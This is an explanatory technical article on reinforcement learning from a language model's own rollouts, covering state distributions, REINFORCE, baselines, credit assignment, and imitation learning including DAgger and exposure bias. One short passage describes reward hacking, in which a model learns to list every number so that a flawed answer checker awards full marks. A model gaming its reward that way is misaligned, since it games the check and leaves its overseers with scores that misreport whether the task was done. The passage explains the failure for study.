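# Reinforcement learning from a model's own fresh attempts: which states it trains on, how one reward is shared over long sequences, and what a flawed reward does

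## What it means to train a model on its own attempts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through scored trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. In the online form, the model generates fresh attempts throughout training, and each round of attempts comes from the model as updated by the previous round. Developers apply this to language models after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns the statistics of a very large body of text. They use it to improve conversation, mathematical reasoning, programming and tool use.

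The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means collecting good answers and training the model to reproduce them. Both methods adjust the same parameters, often on the same problems. They differ in what text comes before each word the model is trained on, and in how much information the training signal provides about that word.

### A small sum, token by token

A language model is given the problem 5 + 2 × 3. It writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. To keep the counting simple, we assume that this model's responses have only three tokens: an intermediate result, a final answer and an end marker. A correct response is "6", "11", end. If the model adds before it multiplies, it writes "7", "21", end.

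The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The *state* is everything that the next choice depends on, so the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the *action* is the next token. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt from the prompt to the end marker, and the *horizon* is its number of steps. The horizon here is three; for a model that reasons at length before it answers, it can be many thousands. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at step $t$,

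$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t .$$

*From r to Q* (2024) sets this out as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of choices made in sequence. Prompts are the starting states, and the next state is simply the old one with the new token attached. In the general definition that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use, an action leads to the next state only with some probability, because a robot's push may or may not topple the cup. A model that only writes text has no such uncertainty, and all the randomness sits in its own choice of tokens. (The uncertainty returns once a model runs programs or searches the web, since the results enter the state and the model did not choose them.) So the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

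$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)\,\pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s_2)\cdots\pi_\theta(a_T \mid s_T),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $T$ for the horizon.

"Markov" means that the present state must hold everything relevant about the past, so the state must be the whole text, not just its last token. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates this with a phrase that has reached "brown", a word that alone carries too little of the history to determine what should follow. In the sum, "21" after "7" and "21" after "6" are the same token in two different states, and a change to its probability that makes sense in one state may not make sense in the other.

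*CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level description with a coarser, response-level description of the same model, in which the whole response is a single action and the prompt is the only state. Both are widely used. The response-level description is simpler, but its horizon is one step, so it cannot represent which token caused a failure.

The *reward* is the number an attempt receives. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns zero to every token except the end marker, which receives the score of the completed response. An answer key would give 1 to the response with "11" and 0 to the one with "21". This is an *outcome reward*, and it is *sparse*, meaning it is uninformative at nearly every step. A *process reward* would also score the intermediate result.

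Once the slip puts "7" in the response, every later state contains it, and no cleanly worked solution passes through any of those states. A model with longer responses might still recover by writing that multiplication comes first and starting over, but a collection of clean solutions contains no examples of this. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how a model trained only on a stronger model's text can make an early mistake that the stronger model never makes, then drift further and further from the states it met in training.

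### How often each state occurs

To compare the states that a model meets in training with those it meets in use, one needs a count. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, defines the *state distribution* of a policy $\pi$ as an average share of steps:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{N_s(x, y)}{T}\right],$$

where $N_s(x, y)$ counts the steps of the rollout that found the model in state $s$.

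This is the average fraction of a rollout's $T$ steps at which the state is exactly $s$, taken over many prompts drawn from the collection $\rho$ and many rollouts produced by the policy.

Conventions vary a little. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows some positions in a response to weigh more than others, with equal weights as the simplest case. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) adds up the probability of meeting $s$ at each step without dividing by length. If all responses have the same length, the summed and averaged versions differ only by a constant factor. If lengths vary, the averaged version gives each token of a long response less weight than each token of a short one.

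The running example has five states. Suppose the policy starts with "6" in 60% of its rollouts and with "7" in the rest, and that this first choice determines everything that follows. Suppose training then raises the 60% to 90% and changes nothing else.

| State | Frequency when 60% of rollouts start with "6" | Frequency when 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The problem, "6" | 0.200 | 0.300 |
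| The problem, "6", "11" | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| The problem, "7" | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| The problem, "7", "21" | 0.133 | 0.033 |

Changing the policy at one state changed the frequencies of all four states after it. This happens generally because, as Zhao and colleagues note, each chosen token becomes part of the next state, so a local change affects all the states that follow.

In ordinary supervised learning, the inputs stay fixed while the model changes. When a model trains on its own rollouts, every update changes the mix of states that the next update will use. This gives the model practice in the states it actually reaches, including those that follow its mistakes, but no practice in any others. If a model began with "6" once in a million rollouts, a batch of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no success, and the scores would give the model nothing to learn from. For this reason,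 Zhao and colleagues separate two conditions. The policy must reach a useful state often enough, and it must give the useful next token enough probability once it is there. The model in the example meets the second condition because it always writes "11" after "6", so all its failures come from not reaching that state.

### One step of training

Levine and colleagues give the basic procedure as a short algorithm. Here is one pass through it with the sum as the only prompt.

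*Sample.* The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, say ten. Six end in "11" and four in "21".

*Score.* The answer key gives the six a reward of 1 and the four a reward of 0.

A score of 1 means little by itself, since every rollout might earn it on an easy problem. The procedure therefore compares each score with a *baseline*, or reference score. The simplest baseline is the batch average, here 0.6. The procedure subtracts it from each score, which gives each success +0.4 and each failure −0.6. These differences estimate the *advantage*, which is how much better a rollout did than the model usually does.

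*Update.* Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens in successful rollouts more probable and those in failed rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The policy gradient, the direction of change that raises the expected reward, determines how each parameter changes.

We then sample ten new rollouts from the updated model and discard the old ones. This takes a lot of compute on large models, but the old rollouts came from a policy that began with "6" in 60% of cases, and the update has changed that policy. Reusing them would mean training on the state distribution of a slightly different model.

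### On-policy and online

People often use "on-policy" and "online" as if they meant the same thing. Training is *on-policy* when the samples come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from anything else, including an older version of the same model. It is *online* when new samples keep arriving during training, and *offline* when the data were fixed before training started. Zhao and colleagues treat the two distinctions as related but separate. Training can be online but off-policy, for example, when an older version of the model generates the new samples.

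Training from a replay buffer is the textbook case of learning that is both online and off-policy. Levine and colleagues describe a learner that adds each new batch of experience to a growing store and trains on all of it, from the first policy's samples to the latest. It is online because data keep arriving, and off-policy because many of the samples came from earlier policies. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places offline learning at the far end of the same spectrum, where the learner has a fixed dataset, possibly from an unknown source, and cannot collect more.

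A less obvious case involves temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities when it produces text. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Samples follow the policy exactly at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 the model that starts with "6" in 60% of its rollouts would do so in about 55%. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that rollouts at any temperature other than 1 are therefore off-policy, even when the model has just produced them.

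Whether training is online is also a matter of degree. Large training systems commonly use one copy of the model to write rollouts and another to receive the updates, and periodically copy the new parameters across. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define a scale by the number of updates $s$ between these synchronisations. Fully online training has $s = 1$, offline training never synchronises after the start ($s = \infty$), and anything between is semi-online. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes the online/offline distinction as often inaccurate in practice, because an "offline" algorithm whose data is regularly refreshed is effectively online.

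The fourth combination, offline and on-policy, hardly exists in the strict sense, because samples from the starting model stop being on-policy after the first update. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, warns that some researchers in preference tuning (training on judgements of which of two answers is better) use "on-policy" more loosely, to include text from the checkpoint where training began. A claim that on-policy data help can therefore refer to samples from the current model or from the starting checkpoint.

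### Where the states come from and where the signal comes from

Nie, an independent researcher, separates two choices that a method's name tends to combine. They are the source of the states at which training adjusts the model and the source of the signal, which is the information about what the model should have done in those states.

| Method | Where the states come from | Where the signal comes from |
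|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed set of example answers | The next token of the example |
| Reinforcement learning | Rollouts from the current policy | A reward, often one per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | Rollouts from the current policy | A second model, the teacher, which grades every token |

Supervised fine-tuning on clean solutions to the little sum would train the model in only three states: at the problem alone, after "6", and after "6", "11". The state after "7" never appears in that data, whatever the model does. Reinforcement learning does reach the state after "7", but the training signal there is a single number. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the rollout and a teacher supplies a signal at each token. In plain distillation, the teacher also writes the text, so the states it trains on place it in the top row.

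Thinking Machines compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach, where the player learns the result of each game but not which move lost it. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the novice's own moves.

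### Three questions

When a model trains on its own attempts, it learns from the states it will meet in use, including its own mistakes. Training on someone else's solution can also be useful, because it can take the model through states it would almost never reach alone. For the model that starts with "6" once in a million rollouts, a single worked example may help more than a very large number of attempts.

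The *value* of a state is the reward to expect from it if the policy carries on as it is. For the model that starts with "6" in 60% of rollouts, the problem alone has a value of 0.6, the state after "6" has a value of 1, and the state after "7" has a value of 0, so the first token decides the reward. After "7", the answer "21" does no further harm and is correct multiplication, since 7 × 3 is 21. But the training step described above gave −0.6 to every token of that rollout, including those that did no harm. Thinking Machines use the same example: the score shows that "21" is wrong, but not whether the error was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. Working out which tokens affected the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. Over enough rollouts the misplaced penalties cancel out, but in a small batch they are noise. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*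 (2026) notes that with one reward at the end, useful credit for single actions may take many rollouts to estimate. This is much harder with thirty thousand tokens than with three.

Suppose the score is wrong because the answer key is a program that only checks whether "11" appears somewhere in the response. A response that lists every whole number up to twenty then gets full marks. Nothing in the loop of sampling, scoring, comparing and updating would detect the error, because the score is the loop's only measure of correctness. If the model produces such a list even once, the update makes lists more probable, so the next batch contains more of them, and each of those also gets full marks. The share of bad examples can therefore grow with every round, whereas in a fixed dataset it stays the same. It can grow because the training data come from the current policy, which is also what made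 the model's own attempts attractive to train on.

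## The credit assignment problem and the first policy-gradient methods, 1961 to 2000

The problem of sharing credit for one result among many choices is much older than language models. In his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) described a learning machine with a "Trainer" that rewards or discourages whatever the machine has just done. The Trainer has to recognise success but need not know how to solve the problem, so the rules of chess or an answer key can fill the role. But a game of chess involves many decisions and has only one result. Minsky called the task of dividing credit for that result among the decisions the credit-assignment problem.

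Minsky quoted Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programs, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" held enough information "to permit any learning at all over available time scales". If a game involves a million decisions, one could give each a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only where the decisions were fairly independent, and that machines built that way were weak problem-solvers.

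His example of a failure was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer and ran them on tasks such as computing the AND of two bits. After a success, each instruction became more likely to appear again at the same place. The machine did learn some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's diagnosis was that an instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the credit belongs to whole groups of instructions. (A language model avoids part of this trouble, because its probabilities depend on the state.)

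Minsky wanted learning systems to have some local measure of success along the way, and he saw one in Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program scored a position by a weighted sum of features, such as mobility and control of the centre. It then looked several moves ahead, scored the positions there, and used the difference between the original score and the one from looking ahead to correct its weights. It could therefore learn at each move without playing the game to the end.

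### Learning from changes in a prediction

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, turned this idea into a general method. His first illustration is a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose the estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare both estimates with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises the estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

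The two are closely related. If $P_t$ is the prediction at step $t$ and $z$ is the final result, the error of any prediction is the sum of the changes that follow it:

$$z - P_t = \sum_{k=t}^{m}\,(P_{k+1} - P_k), \qquad P_{m+1} = z .$$

The intermediate terms cancel. In the problem 5 + 2 × 3, the value was 0.6 at the start and 0 after "7". For a rollout that goes "7", "21", end, the reward falls 0.6 short of the starting value. This difference of −0.6 splits into −0.6, 0 and 0 over the three steps, so all the blame falls on "7".

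Sutton's paper is about prediction, but he and others had already used such changes to train choices. In an *actor-critic* method, an actor chooses the actions while a critic learns to predict the reward, and the changes in the critic's predictions tell the actor which actions helped. (PPO, the algorithm behind much of the early training on human preferences, also has a learned value function in this role.)

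A prediction made later in a game can be a better training signal than the game's actual result. Sutton gives the example of a player who reaches a new position, moves from it into one that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. A method that learns from results alone would rate the new position as good. A temporal-difference method would rate it as bad, because it led to a bad position and the lucky win is weak evidence of its value.

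The temporal-difference method can also fail in this game. If the bad position always led to a win when the player reached it through the new one, the method would undervalue the new position, at least for a while. A language model's state contains the whole text so far, so the critic could in principle take into account which route the rollout had taken, but it may not have learned to do so.

Sutton tested the idea on a random walk over five positions in a line, with an exit at each end. The learner had to predict the chance of leaving on the right, which runs from 1/6 to 5/6 across the positions. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly each change in prediction corrected the earlier predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ the method gives the same result as learning from final outcomes. Sutton used 100 training sets of ten walks each, and $\lambda = 1$ did worst in both of his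 experiments. When the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions settled, $\lambda = 0$ did best, while $\lambda = 1$ fitted the chance outcomes of those ten walks too closely.

With a single pass through the data, the best value of $\lambda$ was about 0.3. At $\lambda = 0$, information about the result moves back only one position per pass, which would be a serious handicap on a long sequence.

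### REINFORCE, line by line

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train a network by reinforcement learning without a critic. His REINFORCE algorithms multiply the final reward by a quantity that the network can compute from its own choices. He derived them for networks of randomly firing units, but the derivation also applies to a language model.

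Take one prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for response $y$. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

The score of a given response does not depend on the model's parameters, so only the probabilities have a gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

This is no use yet, because nobody can list every possible response. An average over responses would be much better, since we can estimate an average from samples. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, which means that $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Putting this in gives

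$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This step is the *log-derivative trick*. Finally, the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

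Each term in the sum is the direction of parameter change that makes the token at step $t$ more probable in the state where the model wrote it. To estimate the gradient, we sample some rollouts, add up the terms for each one, multiply each total by that rollout's reward, and average the results.

We never differentiate $R$, so the reward can come from a person, a test suite or any program that returns a number. If the model also runs tools, the product includes the probability of each tool output. Given the text so far, these probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they disappear when we take the gradient.

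We can check the formula on the little sum by using a single parameter $w$ to control the first token, with the probability of "6" equal to $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $p = 0.6$, the derivative of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.4$ for "6" and $-p = -0.6$ for "7". The reward is 1 after "6" and 0 after "7", so the formula gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 × (−0.6) = 0.24. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative, $p(1-p)$, is also 0.24.

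The same $R(y)$ multiplies the term for every token. Minsky distrusted this equal division, and Williams agreed that it was slow. He found the version for long episodes especially slow, which he attributed to "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". But his theorem shows that equal division gives the right update on average, so the misplaced credit and blame are only noise, which more samples can reduce.

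They cannot do much about the other limitation Williams reported. The method follows the local slope, so it can end up at a false optimum, and he had no general proof that it converges.

### What a baseline does

Instead of the raw reward, one can use $R(y) - b$, where $b$ is the baseline. This adds a term to the gradient, but the average of that term is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

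The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes always add up to 0. The argument works for any $b$ that does not depend on the response. The choice of $b$ does change how much the estimate varies from one rollout to the next. For the little sum, the pushes on $w$ are as follows.

| Baseline | Push after "6" (60% of rollouts) | Push after "7" (40%) | Average push | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
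| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.0384 |
| 0.6, the mean reward | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.0096 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Using the mean reward as the baseline cuts the variance to a quarter of what it is without one. Williams knew that the mean was not quite the best choice, but the baseline that minimizes the variance is harder to estimate, and he judged from early simulations by Dayan that it sped up learning only slightly. A bad baseline is worse than none, because a value of 2 in this example would raise the variance to sixteen times what it is without a baseline, although the average push would still be 0.24.

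Williams required that the baseline not use the reward of the rollout it is applied to. Using the average reward of a batch of ten rollouts as the baseline breaks this rule slightly, because each rollout's own reward makes up one of the ten in the average. This is harmless because it shortens the average gradient by a tenth without changing its direction.

A baseline also helps when all rewards are positive. Suppose an answer that starts with "6" scores 2 and one that starts with "7" scores 1. Without a baseline, every rollout makes its own first token more probable, even if that token is "7", so a model that samples "7" often early in training can get stuck on it. Any baseline between 1 and 2 makes each update favour "6", whichever token the model sampled.

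### The state distribution in the gradient

When the share of rollouts starting with "6" rose from 60% to 90%, the frequencies of all the later states changed too. Expected reward depends on those frequencies, so one would expect its gradient to include a term for how each frequency changes with the parameters. Such a term would be hard to estimate.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a conference paper of 1999 published in 2000, proved that no such term is necessary. Their *policy gradient theorem*, for a reward at the end and no discounting of later rewards, is

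$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s n^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s, a).$$

Here $n^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected number of times a rollout visits state $s$. If all responses have length $T$, this is $T$ times the state distribution $d^{\pi}(s)$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The formula contains $n^{\pi}$ but not its gradient.

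The proof starts from the value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. For a model that writes text and gets its reward at the end, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ equals the value of the next state $s'$, which is the old text with $a$ attached. The product rule then gives

$$\nabla V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \Big[\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

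The last term is the same kind of gradient one token later, so we can expand it the same way, repeatedly, until the response ends. The result is a sum of the first term over every state the response can pass through, weighted by the probability of reaching that state. $Q^{\pi}$ already includes an action's effect on later states, because an action that leads to better states has a higher $Q^{\pi}$.

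Fresh samples matter for this method because running the current policy produces states with the right frequencies, so we do not need to calculate $n^{\pi}$. If we also replace the unknown $Q^{\pi}$ with the rollout's final reward, we get REINFORCE back, and the estimate is unbiased. Rollouts from an older policy produce states with the wrong frequencies. If we reused the 60% model's rollouts after it had reached 90%, the states after "7" would have four times their proper weight unless we corrected for the difference.

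Sutton and colleagues wanted to combine REINFORCE with value functions. In their view, REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods that used value functions, and it had attracted little interest. Methods that only learned values and then picked the action with the highest estimate could fail to converge even on simple problems, because a tiny change in an estimate may switch the chosen action. A small change to a policy's parameters, by contrast, changes its behaviour only a little.

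They also proved that a learned approximation can replace $Q^{\pi}$ without distorting the gradient if it fits the data as well as it can and has a particular form matched to the policy. A separate neural network trained as a critic generally does not meet the second condition. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state, however, never distorts the gradient, by the same argument as before. They recommended using the best available estimate of $V^{\pi}(s)$ as the baseline, which turns $Q^{\pi}$ into the advantage of each action.

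### How much noise one reward carries

A simple model gives a rough idea of how bad equal credit is on a long response. In this model, a response has $T$ tokens, each an independent coin flip between 0 and 1 with its own parameter. The reward is 1 if the first token is 1 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the other tokens. The baseline is 0.5.

For a fair coin flip, Williams's formula gives the derivative of the log-probability as the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability of a 1, which is +1/2 or −1/2. The reward minus the baseline is also +1/2 or −1/2. The push on each parameter is the product of these two values.

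For the first token the two signs always agree, and the push is always +1/4, which is the true gradient. For each of the others the push is +1/4 or −1/4 at random. Squaring and adding gives

$$\text{signal}^2 = \frac{1}{16}, \qquad \text{noise}^2 = \frac{T-1}{16}.$$

With 10,000 tokens, the noise in one rollout is about a hundred times as long as the signal. Averaging $N$ rollouts leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the squared noise to $(T-1)/(16N)$. The noise and signal are equal in length when $N = T-1$, which here means roughly 10,000 rollouts. Even then, the estimated direction is about 45 degrees off. Without the baseline, the same accuracy would take about 20,000 rollouts. With the baseline, Minsky's game with a million decisions would take about a million games, which supports Newell's concern.

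A perfect value function would remove the noise. When the expected reward changes only at the first token, that token would get all the credit, and one rollout would be enough to assign it. But the value function, or critic, has to be learned, and wherever it is wrong it puts credit in the wrong place. A critic therefore needs fewer samples than REINFORCE but risks a systematic error.

The coin-flip model makes credit assignment harder than it is for a real language model, partly because it makes every token as random as possible. In a real model, many tokens are nearly certain, such as the rest of a half-written word. A two-way choice with probabilities of 99% and 1% contributes about a twenty-fifth of the squared noise of a coin flip. If 500 of the 10,000 tokens are coin flips, including the decisive one, and the other 9,500 are 99% certain, the number of rollouts needed falls from 10,000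 to about 875.

The other unrealistic assumption is that each token has its own parameter, so what the coin-flip model learns about one token can't help with another. A language model uses the same parameters throughout, so it can learn to multiply before adding from many positions in many different problems, and the pushes from all of them add up. This is part of why reasoning models can learn at all from one reward per answer. But sharing parameters also makes the random pushes more harmful. In the coin-flip model they change parameters that have no effect on the reward, while in a language model they change parameters that it needs for everything else.

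## Why copied behaviour drifts off course: imitation learning from 1989 and the dispute over its bounds

Copying an expert avoids the noise of a single reward, because the expert's choice gives the learner a target at every step. Training a policy on an expert's demonstrations is called *imitation learning*. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, is supervised fine-tuning on the expert's states and actions. But a good expert rarely visits the states that follow a beginner's mistakes, so the demonstrations seldom cover them. Researchers encountered this problem with vehicles and video games long before they trained language models.

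### A van that had only seen good driving

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, using a camera and a laser range finder. Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on a human's driving. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The image generator varied the van's position, so the data included many off-centre views. The trained network drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

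Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on real images while a person drove. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, and that the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake. A competent driver stays in the centre and so doesn't provide them.

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a follow-up paper, describes using software to create examples of the van off course. The software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the driver's steering to suit each new position. The network learned a road in about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

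This worked because simple geometry determines what the camera would see a metre to the left and how to steer back from there. Nobody has a comparable formula for the text that follows a wrong step in a proof.

### How a small error rate grows with the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much these missing examples can hurt the learner's performance. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, averaged over the $T$ steps of a rollout, which is what a test on held-out demonstrations would measure.

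Write $e_t$ for the error rate at step $t$, so that $e_1 + \dots + e_T = eT$. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which is at most $eT$. After a mistake we assume the worst, which is that every step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. With $C$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

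$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_1 + \dots + e_t) \;\le\; T \cdot eT = eT^2 .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake can spoil.

If the error rate is the same at every step, we can calculate the damage exactly. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the sum. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is

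$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) = T - \frac{1-e}{e}\Big(1-(1-e)^T\Big).$$

For $e = 0.001$ this gives:

| Steps in the rollout | Bad steps if the learner repairs each error at once | Bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

Without recovery, going from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the number of bad steps. The growth slows later only because the number of bad steps can't exceed the length of the rollout.

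The bound is tight, because on some tasks a policy with error rate $e$ does lose an amount that grows as $eT^2$. Ross and Bagnell showed this with an example, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example proves that a policy with error rate $e$ can lose that much, but not that training on demonstrations would produce such a policy.

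### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm in which the learner's own actions determine the training states and the expert provides the targets.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
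2. The learner performs the task, and its mistakes take it to states that the expert never visited.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

On-policy distillation uses the same arrangement, with a teacher model as the expert. Unlike the policy-gradient loop, DAgger keeps its old rollouts, because the expert's advice about a state stays correct whichever policy reached it.

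The guarantee depends on what a mistake costs when someone competent takes over afterwards. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls every later step, and let $e'$ be the learner's error rate on its own states. Start with a rollout that the expert controls throughout. Then hand the first step to the learner, then the first two, and so on until the learner controls all $T$. Each handover adds one more action by the learner, which costs at most $u$ extra if it is wrong and nothing if it is right. Adding up the handovers gives

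$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,e'\,T .$$

If the expert can undo any slip within a step or two, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Seeing its own mistakes therefore helps the learner only where it can recover from them. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid loss that grows as $T^2$, even if it can query the expert while it acts. Their argument relies on states that the learner never met in training and cannot recover from.

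The error rate $e'$ may be larger than the $e$ measured on the expert's states, because the learner's own states include difficult ones. DAgger guarantees an error rate close to that of the best single policy available to the learner on all the states it collected, but for a weak learner even that policy may make many errors.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. The learner was a linear controller that saw a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen, and a human provided the steering. Training on more laps by the human did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each. (The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which makes even a fall recoverable.)

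In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's player also got stuck there in early rounds, but the expert then told it what to do. It eventually travelled about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 long.

The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition. A program that read each letter separately got 82% right. One trained with the correct previous letter as an extra input got 83.6%, and DAgger, which used the program's own guess at the previous letter, got 85.5%. A wrong guess does limited harm here because the program also sees an image of the next letter.

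### Text generators that read their own output

A program that writes text receives no new images as it works, and everything after the prompt is text it wrote itself. It learns by continuing text written by people, but then has to continue its own. This mismatch is known as *exposure bias*.

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tried to close the gap gradually. At each position, the model randomly receives either the true previous token or one it has just produced. It receives mostly true tokens at the start of training, and the share of its own tokens then rises. In image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing tokens with random words gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from adding noise. A model that received only its own tokens from the start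 of training scored only 11.2.

Their speech recognition experiment shows exposure bias most clearly. The ordinary network mislabelled 15% of the short slices of sound when it was given the correct previous label, and 46% when it was given its own (the two figures come from different data sets). Scheduled sampling reduced the 46% to 34.5%. But this time a network trained only on its own predictions did nearly as well, at 35.8%. Bengio and colleagues thought this network had learned to ignore its previous labels and use the sound instead.

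That is a warning about scheduled sampling, because it lacks DAgger's third step and no expert looks at what the model wrote. If the reference solution is "6", "11" and the model writes "7", scheduled sampling still trains it to write "11" next, only because "11" comes second in the reference.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, used two-symbol sequences to show what this does. Suppose the data consist of "hot tea" and "cold beer" in equal numbers. If the model produces "hot" when the training example is "cold beer", the target for the next word is still "beer". If the model is always given its own first word, half of the targets after "hot" are "beer", and the best it can do is ignore the first word. If it is given its own first word half the time, the ideal model under this objective pairs the words correctly in only 75% of cases. More data would not help, because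 the objective's optimum is wrong. Huszár guessed that the captioning results were good partly because training had stopped before reaching that optimum.

He also doubted that the mismatch between training and use was the real problem. Maximising the likelihood of the data pushes a model to give some probability to everything in it. A model too simple to fit the data exactly can do this only by also giving probability to things that never occur. On this view, a limited model trained this way should produce strange output even before any errors compound.

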